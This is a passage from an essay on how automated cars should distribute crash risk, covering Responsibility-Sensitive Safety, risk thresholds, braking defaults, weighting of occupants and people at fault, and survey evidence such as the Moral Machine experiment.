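Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the gap falls below this, the rear car must make a "proper response", which means braking by at least b_min once its response time is over, until the gap is safe again.

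Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car behaving this way never hits the car in front, so long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for this kind of following with a computer-checked proof. The safe gap depends heavily on b_max. If the front car could brake at 10, the rear car would need about 45 metres, and a gap of 40 metres might end in a crash. If engineers assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the required gap would grow to about 65 metres, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

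The model also covers sideways distances, junctions and pedestrians. A car must try to avoid a crash that somebody else's mistake would cause, but only by a manoeuvre that still respects its duties to all other road users. This would rule out swerving at the cyclist, but it doesn't clearly rule out swerving into the barrier, because the formal definition concerns collisions with other road users.

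A car that followed RSS should rarely reach the crossing in such a state, because it would have slowed down before a bend it couldn't see around. When it does, perhaps because its brakes are weaker than the model assumed, RSS provides no way to compare the danger to the pedestrians with the danger to the occupant.

RSS can also discourage helpful behaviour. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that a car can be at fault under RSS for departing from the proper response even when the departure benefited other people. Researchers still use and adapt RSS. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to driving functions that run outside the car. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*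 (2026) uses it only as a secondary check on who was responsible for a simulated crash. The main check is a model that brakes by degrees, which the paper describes as closer to how drivers behave than a switch between safe and unsafe.

### The slightest risk to life

The standard problem with ranked rules is that the top rule can leave the others with almost no effect. Suppose risk to life comes first and all other rules only break ties. Estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, so the controller would hardly ever use the lower rules. It would break ten people's legs to avoid exposing one person to an extra one-in-a-billion chance of death. German law ranks life above property, and that ranking would have the same result if a car applied it to every tiny risk. It would also bring back the freezing robot problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car can be absolutely safe only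 by staying in the parking lot.

The usual reply is to add a threshold, so that the top rule ignores risks below a certain level and the lower rules decide between the manoeuvres that remain. RSS does something similar by disregarding the possibility that the car in front brakes harder than b_max. The Munich planner's ceiling on acceptable risk is another example.

Risk thresholds solve the problem of the car that never leaves the parking lot, but they need careful design because small risks add up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving. A car that made 100 manoeuvres an hour and ignored any risk below one in a million per manoeuvre could be up to 100 times as dangerous as a human driver without crossing its threshold. Limiting the risk per hour of driving avoids this.

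Another design treats two risks as tied if they differ by less than a set amount. Unlike a fixed ceiling on risk, this rule can rank routes in a circle. Suppose a controller ignores differences below one in a million and chooses the faster route when risks are tied. Route A has a risk of 1.0 in a million, B has 1.6 and C has 2.2, and each is faster than the one before. The controller chooses B over A and C over B, because it treats the risks in each pair as tied. But it chooses A over C, because A's risk is lower by 1.2 in a million.

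Under a fixed cap, a small increase in risk can change the decision and greatly increase expected deaths. With the cap of 0.05 at the crossing, the car would hit a barrier that gave the occupant a 0.049 risk of death, but at 0.051 it would swerve at the cyclist instead, with 0.52 expected deaths. Leben's algorithm has the same weakness. Engineers could reduce the problem by letting the car exceed the cap when enough lives depend on it, but the cap would then work much more like a heavy weighting.

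### Braking as the default

Hölzer, who works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz but wrote his article as a doctoral candidate, would avoid most of these calculations by having cars brake. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A car may swerve only if it can reliably estimate the extra risk this creates, and that risk is acceptable.
2. A swerving car may meet people it hasn't detected or whose reactions it can't predict, and off the road it may lose grip, strike obstacles or roll over.
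3. Present systems can't estimate these dangers reliably enough.
4. Braking introduces less uncertainty.

Until systems improve, then, braking should be the default in a crash.

He cites UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, in support. By his account, it allows a car to swerve only if this is at least as safe for occupants and other road users as braking, doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and doesn't force a vehicle in the target lane to brake harder than is manageable.

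This is a reasonable rule for a car with poor estimates. Braking also lowers the speed of any impact, and other drivers are used to it. But reducing uncertainty doesn't necessarily reduce risk. At the crossing, the results of braking are fairly predictable and bad. The barrier doesn't react unpredictably to the car, and braking would lead to fewer expected deaths only if the occupant's true risk were above 0.61, rather than the estimated 0.40. With ten pedestrians, braking would lead to more expected deaths than hitting the barrier, even if the barrier were certain to kill the occupant. Hölzer claims that braking also fits Paulo and Kirchmair's rules, which include saving the greatest number, but in these cases it doesn't.

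Regulation 157 doesn't clearly support him either. Hitting the barrier is less safe for the occupant than braking, but safer for everyone taken together. Whether the first condition permits it depends on whether the car must protect each group separately.

His word "until" suggests a default that better evidence can override. A programmer could implement this by letting the car leave its lane only if that would reduce expected deaths by at least 0.10 compared with braking. The car would then hit the barrier, which reduces them by 0.21. If the lorry blocked the right-hand side, the car would brake, because swerving at the cyclist reduces them by only 0.09. A larger margin would protect more cyclists from misjudged swerves, but cars that stayed in lane would hit more pedestrians.

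## Passengers, bystanders and people at fault

A car that brakes at the crossing keeps its occupant almost completely safe but leaves two pedestrians in danger. Some buyers would want it to brake no matter how well it could predict the results of swerving. Other people hold that whoever brings a car onto the road should bear the danger it causes, and many would have less sympathy for the pedestrians if they had run out against a red light. In all of these views, how much a person's risk counts depends on their role in the situation.

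### The tunnel case

In 2014 the philosopher Jason Millar described an automated car approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road. A child tries to run across, trips and falls in the middle of the lane. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the entrance and kill its passenger.

If a car must either hit a child or hit a wall and kill its passenger, with one certain death either way, minimising expected deaths doesn't determine which it hits. Giving the passenger's life even slightly more weight than the child's makes the car hit the child, and giving it slightly less makes the car hit the wall.

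Millar also asked who should decide. He compared the choice to a decision about end-of-life care, and argued that engineers who make it without regard to the user's wishes are being paternalistic. The comparison would be apt if only the passenger's life were at stake. But a patient who refuses treatment doesn't normally kill anyone else, whereas a passenger who chooses not to hit the wall kills the child, who has no say in the decision.

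The Open Roboethics Initiative polled readers of a robotics website on Millar's case. Of those who responded, 64% wanted the car to hit the child and 36% wanted it to hit the wall. When asked who should decide, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the designer or manufacturer. The poll is weak evidence about the general public because the respondents volunteered and Millar's wording puts them in the passenger's seat. Parents of small children might have answered differently if the wording had put them at the roadside.

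### Arguments for protecting the occupant first

In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a manager at Mercedes-Benz, seemed to say that the company's self-driving cars would put passengers before bystanders. Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, reports what he told the magazine Car and Driver. If only one death can be prevented for certain, he said, "Save the one in the car." He reasoned that crashes are chaotic, so nobody can predict what will happen to the other person after a car sacrifices its occupant.

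This argument is about uncertainty, which a controller that works with probabilities can already take into account. At the crossing, hitting the barrier instead of braking adds 0.39 to the occupant's risk and removes 0.60 from the pedestrians'. Some of the pedestrians' danger might remain after the car turned away, because a car behind might hit them. The barrier would still give fewer expected deaths unless more than 35% of that danger remained.

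Daimler, then Mercedes's parent company, soon called the quotation incorrect and denied ever having decided in favour of occupants, in a statement printed in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems are entitled to weigh the value of human lives. Car and Driver told Jalopnik that nobody had yet notified it of an error. A buyer still can't tell from Daimler's statement what the car would do in Millar's tunnel, where it must either hold its course or turn.

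A more promising argument is that the owner has paid for the car and might expect it to protect her as a bodyguard would. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that passengers may see the car as a proxy acting for them in traffic. A car that never shielded a passenger and her family would not reflect ties that matter a great deal to her. Evans and colleagues conclude only that being a passenger should count as one factor among several.

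But a contract binds only the people who sign it. A bodyguard may step in front of his client, but he may not pull a passer-by into the line of fire, however much the client pays him. The pedestrians at the crossing didn't sign the sales contract, so it can't reduce the care that the manufacturer owes them. At most it might settle cases that are otherwise tied, such as the tunnel case.

People may also have some permission to put their own survival first, with or without a contract. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen imagines Sherry, a careful driver whose car goes out of control in freak circumstances. She can hit Peter, who is sunbathing in a park, or steer into a ravine and risk her own life. Kauppinen leaves open whether she may save herself, because requiring her to choose the ravine might be too demanding. But he thinks a neutral third party steering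 the car by remote control would have to send it into the ravine.

An engineer seems closer to the person with the remote control than to Sherry, since she isn't being asked to give up her own life. Suppose the owner chose the car's setting instead and claimed Sherry's permission for herself. She would be choosing in advance and without pressure, when she is morally required to do much less. If one ride in ten million led to a case like the crossing, a car that hit the barrier instead of braking would raise her risk of death by about one in 26 million per ride. It isn't unreasonable to ask anyone to accept that. The risk to any particular pedestrian is just as remote in advance, but the total risk to pedestrians is larger.

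### Arguments for putting the danger on the occupant

Kauppinen thinks that the user of an automated car should normally bear the higher chance of harm. His argument relies on a notion of liability from the philosophy of self-defence. People are liable to a harm if something they did has cost them their right not to suffer it. They needn't deserve the harm or be to blame for anything. Applied to a case like Sherry's, but with a self-driving car, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

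1. Even a conscientious user chooses to do something that she knows, or should know, may put other people in serious danger.
2. She usually has reasonable alternatives.
3. Someone who voluntarily creates such a danger, and could reasonably have avoided doing so, is liable to some degree if the danger materialises.
4. Someone sunbathing in a park isn't liable, because the chance that sunbathing will force a choice between lives is negligible.
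5. Other things being equal, whoever controls the risk should shift it from people who aren't liable to people who are.

So the car should be set to take the ravine. Kauppinen accepts that a careful user is only slightly liable, and would prefer Jerry, the user in his example, to share the burden with the sunbather. But they can't share it, so Jerry's slight liability is enough reason for him to face all the danger.

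The argument is convincing for a driver who takes a large car out for fun, but weaker for many other occupants. A child in the back seat didn't choose to make the trip, and Kauppinen himself excuses a driver who is rushing a heart-attack victim to hospital. Someone who hails a driverless taxi adds less danger if the taxi would have been driving anyway. The controller usually can't tell these people apart, so a rule that treats every occupant as liable will often be wrong.

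A related argument is that passengers consented to the risk by getting into the car. That holds only if somebody told them what the car would do and they could realistically have travelled another way. Pedestrians also know that roads are dangerous, but few people would say that they consent to being run over when they cross one.

Kauppinen's view would give the occupant's risk less weight than other people's. This makes no difference at the crossing, because a car that counts everyone equally already hits the barrier, but it would matter if the barrier were deadlier. With equal weights, the car swerves toward the cyclist once the occupant's risk of death at the barrier exceeds 0.52. If her risk counted only half as much, the car would hit the barrier even if the impact were certain to kill her.

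### What people approve of and what they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans about both in six online surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. They excluded anyone who failed a simple question about the situation, typically a tenth of the sample. The answers came from 1,928 participants.

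| Participants | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Sacrificing one passenger or killing ten pedestrians | 76% thought the sacrifice more moral |
| 451 | The same sacrifice, saving from 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved one, and approval rose with the number |
| 259 | Buying a car that might sacrifice them and a family member | Median likelihood of 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protects its passengers |
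| 267 | Sharing out 100 points among algorithms | Killing the passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own |
| 376 | Making such sacrifices a legal requirement | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 393 | Buying a car under such a regulation | Median likelihood of 21, against 59 without the regulation |

Participants in the first survey also rated the most moral way to program the car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median answer was 85. Imagining a family member in the car lowered approval of sacrificing the passenger, but average approval stayed above the midpoint.

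The gap between approving and buying appeared in separate samples and with different kinds of question, so it probably doesn't depend on wording. Its size is less certain, because nobody in the surveys bought a car, the deaths in the scenarios were inevitable, and the question about buying drew attention to a danger that a real customer might never think of. The respondents were Mechanical Turk workers, who don't represent the US population. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that these attitudes date from the very beginning of a public debate and might not last.

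Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, posed the same dilemma to language models. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained to pursue its own interest endorsed saving more lives but was less willing to buy a car that would do so when family members were at risk. A version trained on a moral rule that treats everyone alike kept the same preference whoever was on board, and the original model consistently favoured other people over itself. These results are evidence about how training affects a model's answers, and they don't confirm the 2016 findings about human buyers.

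### Weighting the occupant's risk

Protecting passengers can be a matter of degree. Suppose the car in the crossing example multiplies the occupant's risk by a weight k, adds everyone else's risk and chooses the lowest total:

- braking in lane scores 0.60 + 0.01k
- swerving left scores 0.50 + 0.02k
- hitting the barrier scores 0.40k

| Weight on the occupant | What the car does | Occupant's risk | Expected deaths |
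|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.3 | Hits the barrier | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| From about 1.3 to 10 | Swerves at the cyclist | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Above 10 | Brakes in lane | 0.01 | 0.61 |

Even a mild preference for the occupant therefore transfers the danger to the cyclist, who wasn't in the car's path. Increasing the weight from 2 to 9 changes nothing here, but raising it past 10 improves the occupant's chances by one percentage point and puts each pedestrian at a 30% risk of death.

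The surveys suggest that many people would choose a weight in the middle range. Most participants rejected sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but Bonnefon and colleagues report strong support when the sacrifice saved five or more. Someone who holds both views may be giving the passenger a weight between 1 and 5. Most weights in that range send the car at the cyclist, a result participants weren't asked about.

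### Why individual choice can leave everyone worse off

If owners could set the weight themselves, each would have a reason to set it high. Suppose an owner in a case like the crossing is equally likely to be the occupant, the cyclist or either pedestrian. Her own car's setting affects her safety only when she is the occupant, and otherwise her safety depends on the settings other people chose. The table gives her probability of dying in such a case, where an impartial car hits the barrier and a selfish one brakes.

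| | Everyone else's car is impartial | Everyone else's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Her car is impartial | 10% | 25% |
| Her car is selfish | 0.25% | 15.25% |

A passenger is safer in a selfish car, whatever cars other people choose. But if everyone chooses a selfish car, her risk is 15.25%, compared with 10% if everyone chooses a self-sacrificing one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits the survey results, in which participants welcomed self-sacrificing cars on the road but were reluctant to own one.

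Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed in 2017 to give users this choice through an "ethical knob", a control that sets how far the car favours its passengers or other people. The knob is attractive because a user who picks the setting can't complain that an engineer imposed it on her. Geisslinger and colleagues also consider user choice an important requirement, but they want the weights in their planner to come from a consensus of all road users. These aims are hard to combine, because a consensus on equal weights has little effect if every owner can set the car to favour its passengers.

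In *Here's a Terrible Idea*, Lin (2014) opposes adjustable settings of this kind. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks a setting is to blame for its victims. It seems she would be, at least in part, but the manufacturer would also have sold her the option knowing who was likely to suffer from it.

Gogoll and Müller concluded from the prisoner's dilemma that the state should require every car to use the same harm-minimising setting. They doubted that manufacturers could agree on a standard by themselves, because these companies compete worldwide and the standard would go against their customers' preferences. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) gives a similar reason for doubt, noting that firms typically base their decisions on what consumers want.

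The case for a mandatory setting is strong if people change places. It is weaker for someone like the commuter who is inside the car as often as on the crossing. She is safer if all cars brake than if they all hit the barrier, so she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. If she never cycles, she would be safest under a rule that made every car swerve at the cyclist, which would leave her with a 1% risk. A majority of people like her could vote for a mandatory weight of 2 purely out of self-interest. The argument therefore supports having a common rule more firmly than it supports any particular one.

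Minimising harm would also give people a reason to travel together. With a second occupant at the same risk, hitting the barrier would cause 0.80 expected deaths and swerving left would cause 0.54, so the car would spare its passengers and endanger the cyclist. Gogoll and Müller considered whether people might pay companions to ride along for protection and thought it highly unlikely. They are surely right, because such cases are so rare.

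Bonnefon and colleagues see a more serious problem. If a mandatory setting puts buyers off, the delay in adopting safer cars may kill more people than the setting saves. Invented but not absurd figures illustrate how this could happen. Suppose human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, or 50 in 100 million half-hour trips. Suppose also that driverless cars would prevent half of these, and that ten of the trips would end in a case like the crossing. Giving occupants a weight of 2 would cause 0.12 more deaths in each of the ten cases, or 1.2 in total, compared with the 25 that automation prevents. If the weighting led people to make about 5% more trips in driverless cars, it would prevent as many deaths as it caused.

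This is the best argument for favouring occupants, but it depends on how customers behave, which their answers to a 2015 survey might not predict well. Waymo and Baidu mostly sell rides, not cars. A passenger on a twenty-minute taxi ride doesn't choose the taxi's software, and she may cross the road in front of another driverless taxi when she gets out.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that these vehicles should have neither personal nor mandatory ethics settings. But the behavior of a car without a setting still implies a weighting of the people involved. If it brakes at the crossing, it acts the same way as a car set to count its occupant more than ten times as much as anyone else.

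### People who cause the danger

Kauppinen tests whether it would matter if the pedestrians were at fault. In a case he calls Reckless, three young men racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can't stop, and can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath where a man called Sven is walking back from lunch. Kauppinen thinks the driver must not steer at Sven, even though three people will probably die instead of one, because the three created the danger for a bit of fun and Sven shouldn't bear the consequences.

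Sven is also outside the danger until the driver turns, so the case alone doesn't show that he is protected because the other three are at fault. Hübner and White would protect him as an uninvolved person whatever the three had done. Kauppinen's companion case, Lost Runners, separates the two explanations. Three marathon runners follow misleading signs off the closed route and jump over a traffic barrier in front of a car. They reasonably believe there is no traffic. The numbers and positions are much the same as before, but Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the one person walking nearby. A reader who objects to that as strongly as to hitting Sven is probably responding to the redirected danger, not to fault.

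On Kauppinen's account, people are responsible for a dangerous situation only if they meet all of these conditions:

- they were in a position to know that their action created a non-negligible risk of it
- they could have done something else without unreasonable cost to themselves or others
- they acted voluntarily

The lost runners do not meet the knowledge condition. He defends the account partly by asking what rules people could reasonably reject. Someone who had a fair chance to avoid the danger has a weaker complaint about bearing it than someone who had none.

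That seems right, but the three still have a complaint, even if it is a weaker one. Jumping over a wall without looking is stupid, but death is a disproportionate penalty for it. Kauppinen answers that the three don't deserve to die and that he isn't proposing a punishment. He argues that somebody has to be harmed, and that it would be unfair to make Sven suffer for their choice. This answer is more convincing when the other person is wholly innocent, like Sven, than when it is the car's occupant, who is slightly liable too on Kauppinen's own view.

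An engineer could represent fault as a discount on a person's risk. In the crossing example, with the occupant's weight at 1, a discount of d on both pedestrians gives braking a score of 0.60 × (1 − d) + 0.01. This falls below the barrier's 0.40 when d exceeds 35%. A discount of 30% would not change the car's behaviour, while one of 40% would make the car brake, shifting most of the risk from the occupant to the pedestrians and raising expected deaths from 0.40 to 0.61. If only one pedestrian had crossed unlawfully, the discount on that person would have to exceed 70% to make the car brake, and the law-abiding pedestrian would then face the same 30% risk as the other.

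A discount also differs from the loss of a right because a large enough group can outweigh it. In Reckless, if the truck would certainly kill whoever it hit, a discount of more than two-thirds would protect Sven against three men, but even a 90% discount wouldn't protect him against more than ten. Kauppinen's rule sets no such threshold, though he allows that preventing a catastrophe could justify harming someone who isn't liable.

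### Helmets and sturdier cars

Past choices also affect who gets hurt in ways that don't involve fault, as with the two motorcyclists in the objection to Leben's algorithm. Suppose the rider with the helmet has a 40% chance of dying if the car hits him and the rider without one has a 60% chance. A car that minimises expected deaths hits the rider with the helmet.

Kauppinen's conditions give no reason to treat the two riders differently, because riding without a helmet didn't cause the emergency. It only made the injuries worse. Discounting the bareheaded rider's risk by more than a third, on the view that he is at fault and should bear the harm, would shift the harm to him and raise expected deaths from 0.40 to 0.60.

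A third policy would have the car ignore helmets and choose between the riders at random, with 0.50 expected deaths. This results in one more death in every ten such cases than targeting the helmeted rider does, but it avoids putting people at greater risk for wearing a helmet. The Munich planner already comes close to this policy, because its harm formula has no input for helmets. The extra deaths seem justified when the two riders are otherwise alike. They would be harder to justify if the helmet made the difference between a bruise and near-certain death.

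The owner of a sturdy car is in a similar position to the helmeted rider. If her risk of death at the barrier were 60%, a car minimising expected deaths would swerve at the cyclist and leave her with a 2% risk. If she bought a stronger car that cut her risk at the barrier to 40%, the same rule would make the car hit the barrier. Paying for better protection would raise her risk in this situation twentyfold, though she would still gain overall, as the helmeted rider does. Few people would want the car to disregard her protection, because a cyclist would then have to take the impact that the car was built to absorb.

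### Claims and valences

Evans and colleagues propose ethical valence theory, a general method for combining considerations like these. Every road user has a claim on how the car behaves, and the claim is stronger the more severely a collision would injure that person. Each person also has a valence, a weight that depends on the category they belong to. The car compares the claims and acts on the strongest. The passenger's claim may be the strongest in ordinary driving, but in an unavoidable collision a pedestrian's may be stronger because a pedestrian has no vehicle to absorb the impact.

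Under the theory, different people's claims also cannot be added together, so the result at the crossing is the same as when claims are compared in pairs. The car brakes unless the pedestrians' valence is at least 1.3 times the occupant's.

Evans and colleagues leave the choice of valences to the car's designers, but want it to reflect what the public finds acceptable. They mention that a rule such as Germany's ban on distinguishing people by personal features would leave little more than categories like "cyclist" and "pedestrian". The theory lets engineers assign a weight to passengers or to people at fault, but someone still has to justify that weight. Public expectations can't justify it alone, since the people surveyed in 2015 expected different things of their own cars than of other people's.

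### How a planner could discount responsibility

The responsibility term in the Munich planner is an attempt to account for fault in working software. Geisslinger and colleagues give each road user a responsibility value r, from 0 to just under 1, and subtract that share of the person's risk from the total. They keep r below 1 because the planner would otherwise ignore that person's risk entirely.

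The value of r depends partly on traffic rules. For each road user, the planner works out a reachable set, which is the area the person could physically and lawfully reach in a given time. If a predicted collision lies inside this area, the person isn't responsible for it under traffic rules. If it lies outside but is still physically possible, the person must have broken a rule to be there, and r goes up by an amount that Geisslinger and colleagues leave open.

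Drivers also get a small amount of responsibility, r, for the mass of their vehicles, whatever they do, because there would be hardly any road deaths without motor traffic. This is close to Kauppinen's view of users. Another part of r depends on who had room to avoid the collision, so a driver who runs into the back of another car bears more responsibility than the driver in front.

At the crossing, the full planner with equal weights on its principles would switch from the barrier to braking when the pedestrians' r exceeded about 0.34, close to the 0.35 in the simpler calculation. Giving the occupant 10% less weight because of her car's mass would raise the switching point in the simpler calculation to 0.415.

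Geisslinger and colleagues worry that pedestrians will step in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop, and they include the term partly in the hope of discouraging this. It probably wouldn't do much, because someone who counts on a car stopping expects no collision and so is unlikely to think about the car's priorities in one.

The discount could do more harm in ordinary traffic, because the planner uses the same objective there. If r is 0.5 for a pedestrian who crosses away from the lights, a 2% risk to her counts as 1%, while comfort and progress keep their full weight. The car might then brake later for her or pass closer, even when it could easily avoid any danger. Engineers could prevent this by applying the discount only when every available manoeuvre endangers someone.

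### A child and someone running for their life

Suppose the two pedestrians at the crossing are a five-year-old who has run into the road after a ball and her father, who has run after her. Both are crossing against the lights. The planner's reachable sets would mark both as breaking the rules, and with an r of 0.4 the car would brake, exposing each of them to a 30% risk of death.

Kauppinen's conditions excuse both the child and her father. The child can't understand the danger she creates. Her father fully understands it, but his alternative was to leave her there alone, which it would be unreasonable to expect of him. The car should therefore count their risks in full and hit the barrier. It might recognise the child by her size and set her r to zero, using her age as evidence of what she could have known, but it would find it much harder to recognise why the father ran.

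Someone fleeing an attacker presents the same difficulty. Kauppinen says his three young men would be excused if they had been running from a terrorist attack, because staying put would have been too dangerous. On camera they might look just as they do in Reckless. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that their planner can't tell a careless pedestrian from one running for his life, but think imperfect information shouldn't stop engineers from including ethical considerations.

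The planner can also discount the wrong person's risk. In an example of Kauppinen's, two people push a third into the path of a car after a supposed insult. Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer at the two if she can, because they are responsible. The planner would discount the victim's risk, because he is outside his reachable set, in the road where he has no right to be, while the pushers are standing lawfully on the pavement. Correcting this mistake wouldn't make the result much more comfortable, since discounting the pushers' risk by over 50% would make the car mount the pavement to hit them.

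Kauppinen takes such difficulties as a reason to restrict automated driving where cars mix closely with people, because humans are fairly good at judging who acted recklessly. They are good at it when they have time to think. A driver with a second to react mostly acts on instinct, as Geisslinger and colleagues point out, and probably doesn't consider why somebody is in the road. Automated cars are therefore at less of a disadvantage than Kauppinen suggests.

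Not knowing why people cross unlawfully weakens the case for a discount, by an amount that an engineer can calculate. Suppose careless pedestrians deserve a 50% discount, but the car can't tell them from people with an excuse, who deserve none. If 20% of those who cross unlawfully have an excuse, the right average discount is 40%, and the car should brake. If 40% have one, the right average is 30%, and the car should hit the barrier. The decision changes when the share with an excuse reaches 30%, and the actual share may be quite different outside a primary school than outside a nightclub.

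## Whether age, sex or status should count

Age, sex, health and social status are personal characteristics, facts about who someone is rather than what they are doing or where they are. Giving less weight to a pedestrian who is at fault at least depends on something the pedestrian did, whereas nobody chooses to be 80 and few people choose to be poor. Yet many of us have firm views about whether a car should spare a child or a pensioner.

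### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to find out what people think about this was the Moral Machine, an online game launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

A visitor to the site sees a driverless car that can't avoid killing someone, with a picture of each possible outcome. In one example, the brakes have failed and three elderly people are crossing against the signal. They die if the car stays on course, and the man, woman and boy inside the car die if it swerves. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer.

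Each group has one to five characters drawn from a set of 20. A session consists of 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other twelve cover six features, with two dilemmas for each: sex, age, fitness, social status, number of characters, and species (people against pets). These twelve also vary at random in which group survives if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. About 26 million different dilemmas are possible.

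A single answer doesn't reveal much. Someone who saves the man, the woman and the boy may care about the boy's age, about the red signal or about protecting passengers. Awad and colleagues therefore used conjoint analysis, which estimates the influence of each feature across a large number of choices while the other features vary. For each one they calculated a gap:

gap = probability of sparing characters with the feature − probability of sparing characters with the opposite feature

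The gap for age was 0.49. Visitors would produce that gap if they spared the young in 745 of 1,000 dilemmas that set young people against old people (0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49). *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine gaps.

| Visitors tended to spare | Over | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| People | Pets | 0.58 |
| The larger group | The smaller group | 0.51 |
| The young | The elderly | 0.49 |
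| People crossing legally | People crossing illegally | 0.35 |
| People of higher status | People of lower status | 0.35 |
| Fit people | Less fit people | 0.16 |
| Women | Men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 |
| Those who survive if the car stays on course | Those who survive if it swerves | 0.06 |

Of the individual characters, visitors most often spared the baby, the little girl, the little boy and the pregnant woman.

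The gap of 0.49 is an average, and the data in the table can't distinguish a widely shared preference from a strong preference held by some visitors. Everyone might favour the young about three times out of four, or half the visitors might always save the young while the other half ignored age.

Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about their own age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any preference. Women were keener than men to spare women, for example, but men also spared women more often than they spared men.

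Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar results. Three clusters emerged:

- a Western cluster, with North America and many European countries
- an Eastern cluster, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories with French influence

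The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had an unusually strong preference for women and for fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

The clusters are easy to over-interpret. Before grouping the countries, the researchers rescaled all nine preferences to count equally, so a small absolute difference on one feature could matter as much as a large difference on another. A country that favours the young less than other countries do may still favour them over the old. But the differences between countries don't look random. Countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly, and respondents from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally.

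The sample is the main weakness. People took part because they had come across the site and wanted to play. With 40 million decisions the random error is tiny, but the size of the sample doesn't remove the bias from self-selection. Awad and colleagues themselves say that policymakers shouldn't treat the data as the final word. Hölzer also points out that too few people in Africa took part for a distinct African cluster to emerge. Visitors also knew for certain who everyone was and who would die, information that no controller has.

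### When equal treatment is an option

The game did not let visitors choose to ignore age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this had created much of the apparent preference for unequal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain eight questions about how to program cars. About half had to choose, for instance, between killing children to save elderly people and killing elderly people to save children. The others could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally.

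Without the third option, the answers resembled the Moral Machine's, with 87.7% choosing women over men and 96.1% choosing children over the elderly. When the third option was available, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally, and 77.3% wanted it to treat children and the elderly equally. Support for saving people of higher status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, according to figures Hölzer quotes.

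The wording may have exaggerated the change, because "treat equally" was the only answer that didn't mention killing. The Moral Machine team replied that this option could just as accurately have said that the car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most participants still chose equal treatment for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Support was lower for age, at 61.1%, with 38.8% wanting to save the young. A small majority (53.1%) preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

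In a third study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered age, sex and status. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants had to accept or reject age, sex and status together. Anyone who wanted to protect children but disliked a sexist car could reject sex as a factor only by rejecting age too.

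The two research teams' results on age conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the Moral Machine's visitors had held the views of Bigman and Gray's second sample, and those who wanted to ignore age had answered at random. The 38.8% who favoured the young would always have saved them, and the rest would have saved them about half the time. The gap between the young's and the old's chances of being saved would have been about 0.39, most of the 0.49 that the game found, even though six in ten visitors didn't want age to count. The same assumptions don't explain the game's result for status. At most 15.3% of the second sample wanted to favour one side, which could produce a gap of only about 0.15, and the game found 0.35.

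The Moral Machine team found the same discrepancy in their own data. After a session, visitors could open a page with a slider for each feature and drag it to the middle if they thought the feature shouldn't matter. Among the 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider, the preferences for people over pets, larger groups, the young and the law-abiding remained strong. For sex and fitness, the most common position was the middle. Status was the only feature where the slider settings clearly differed from the choices in the game, since visitors had favoured executives over homeless people but set the slider to equal treatment.

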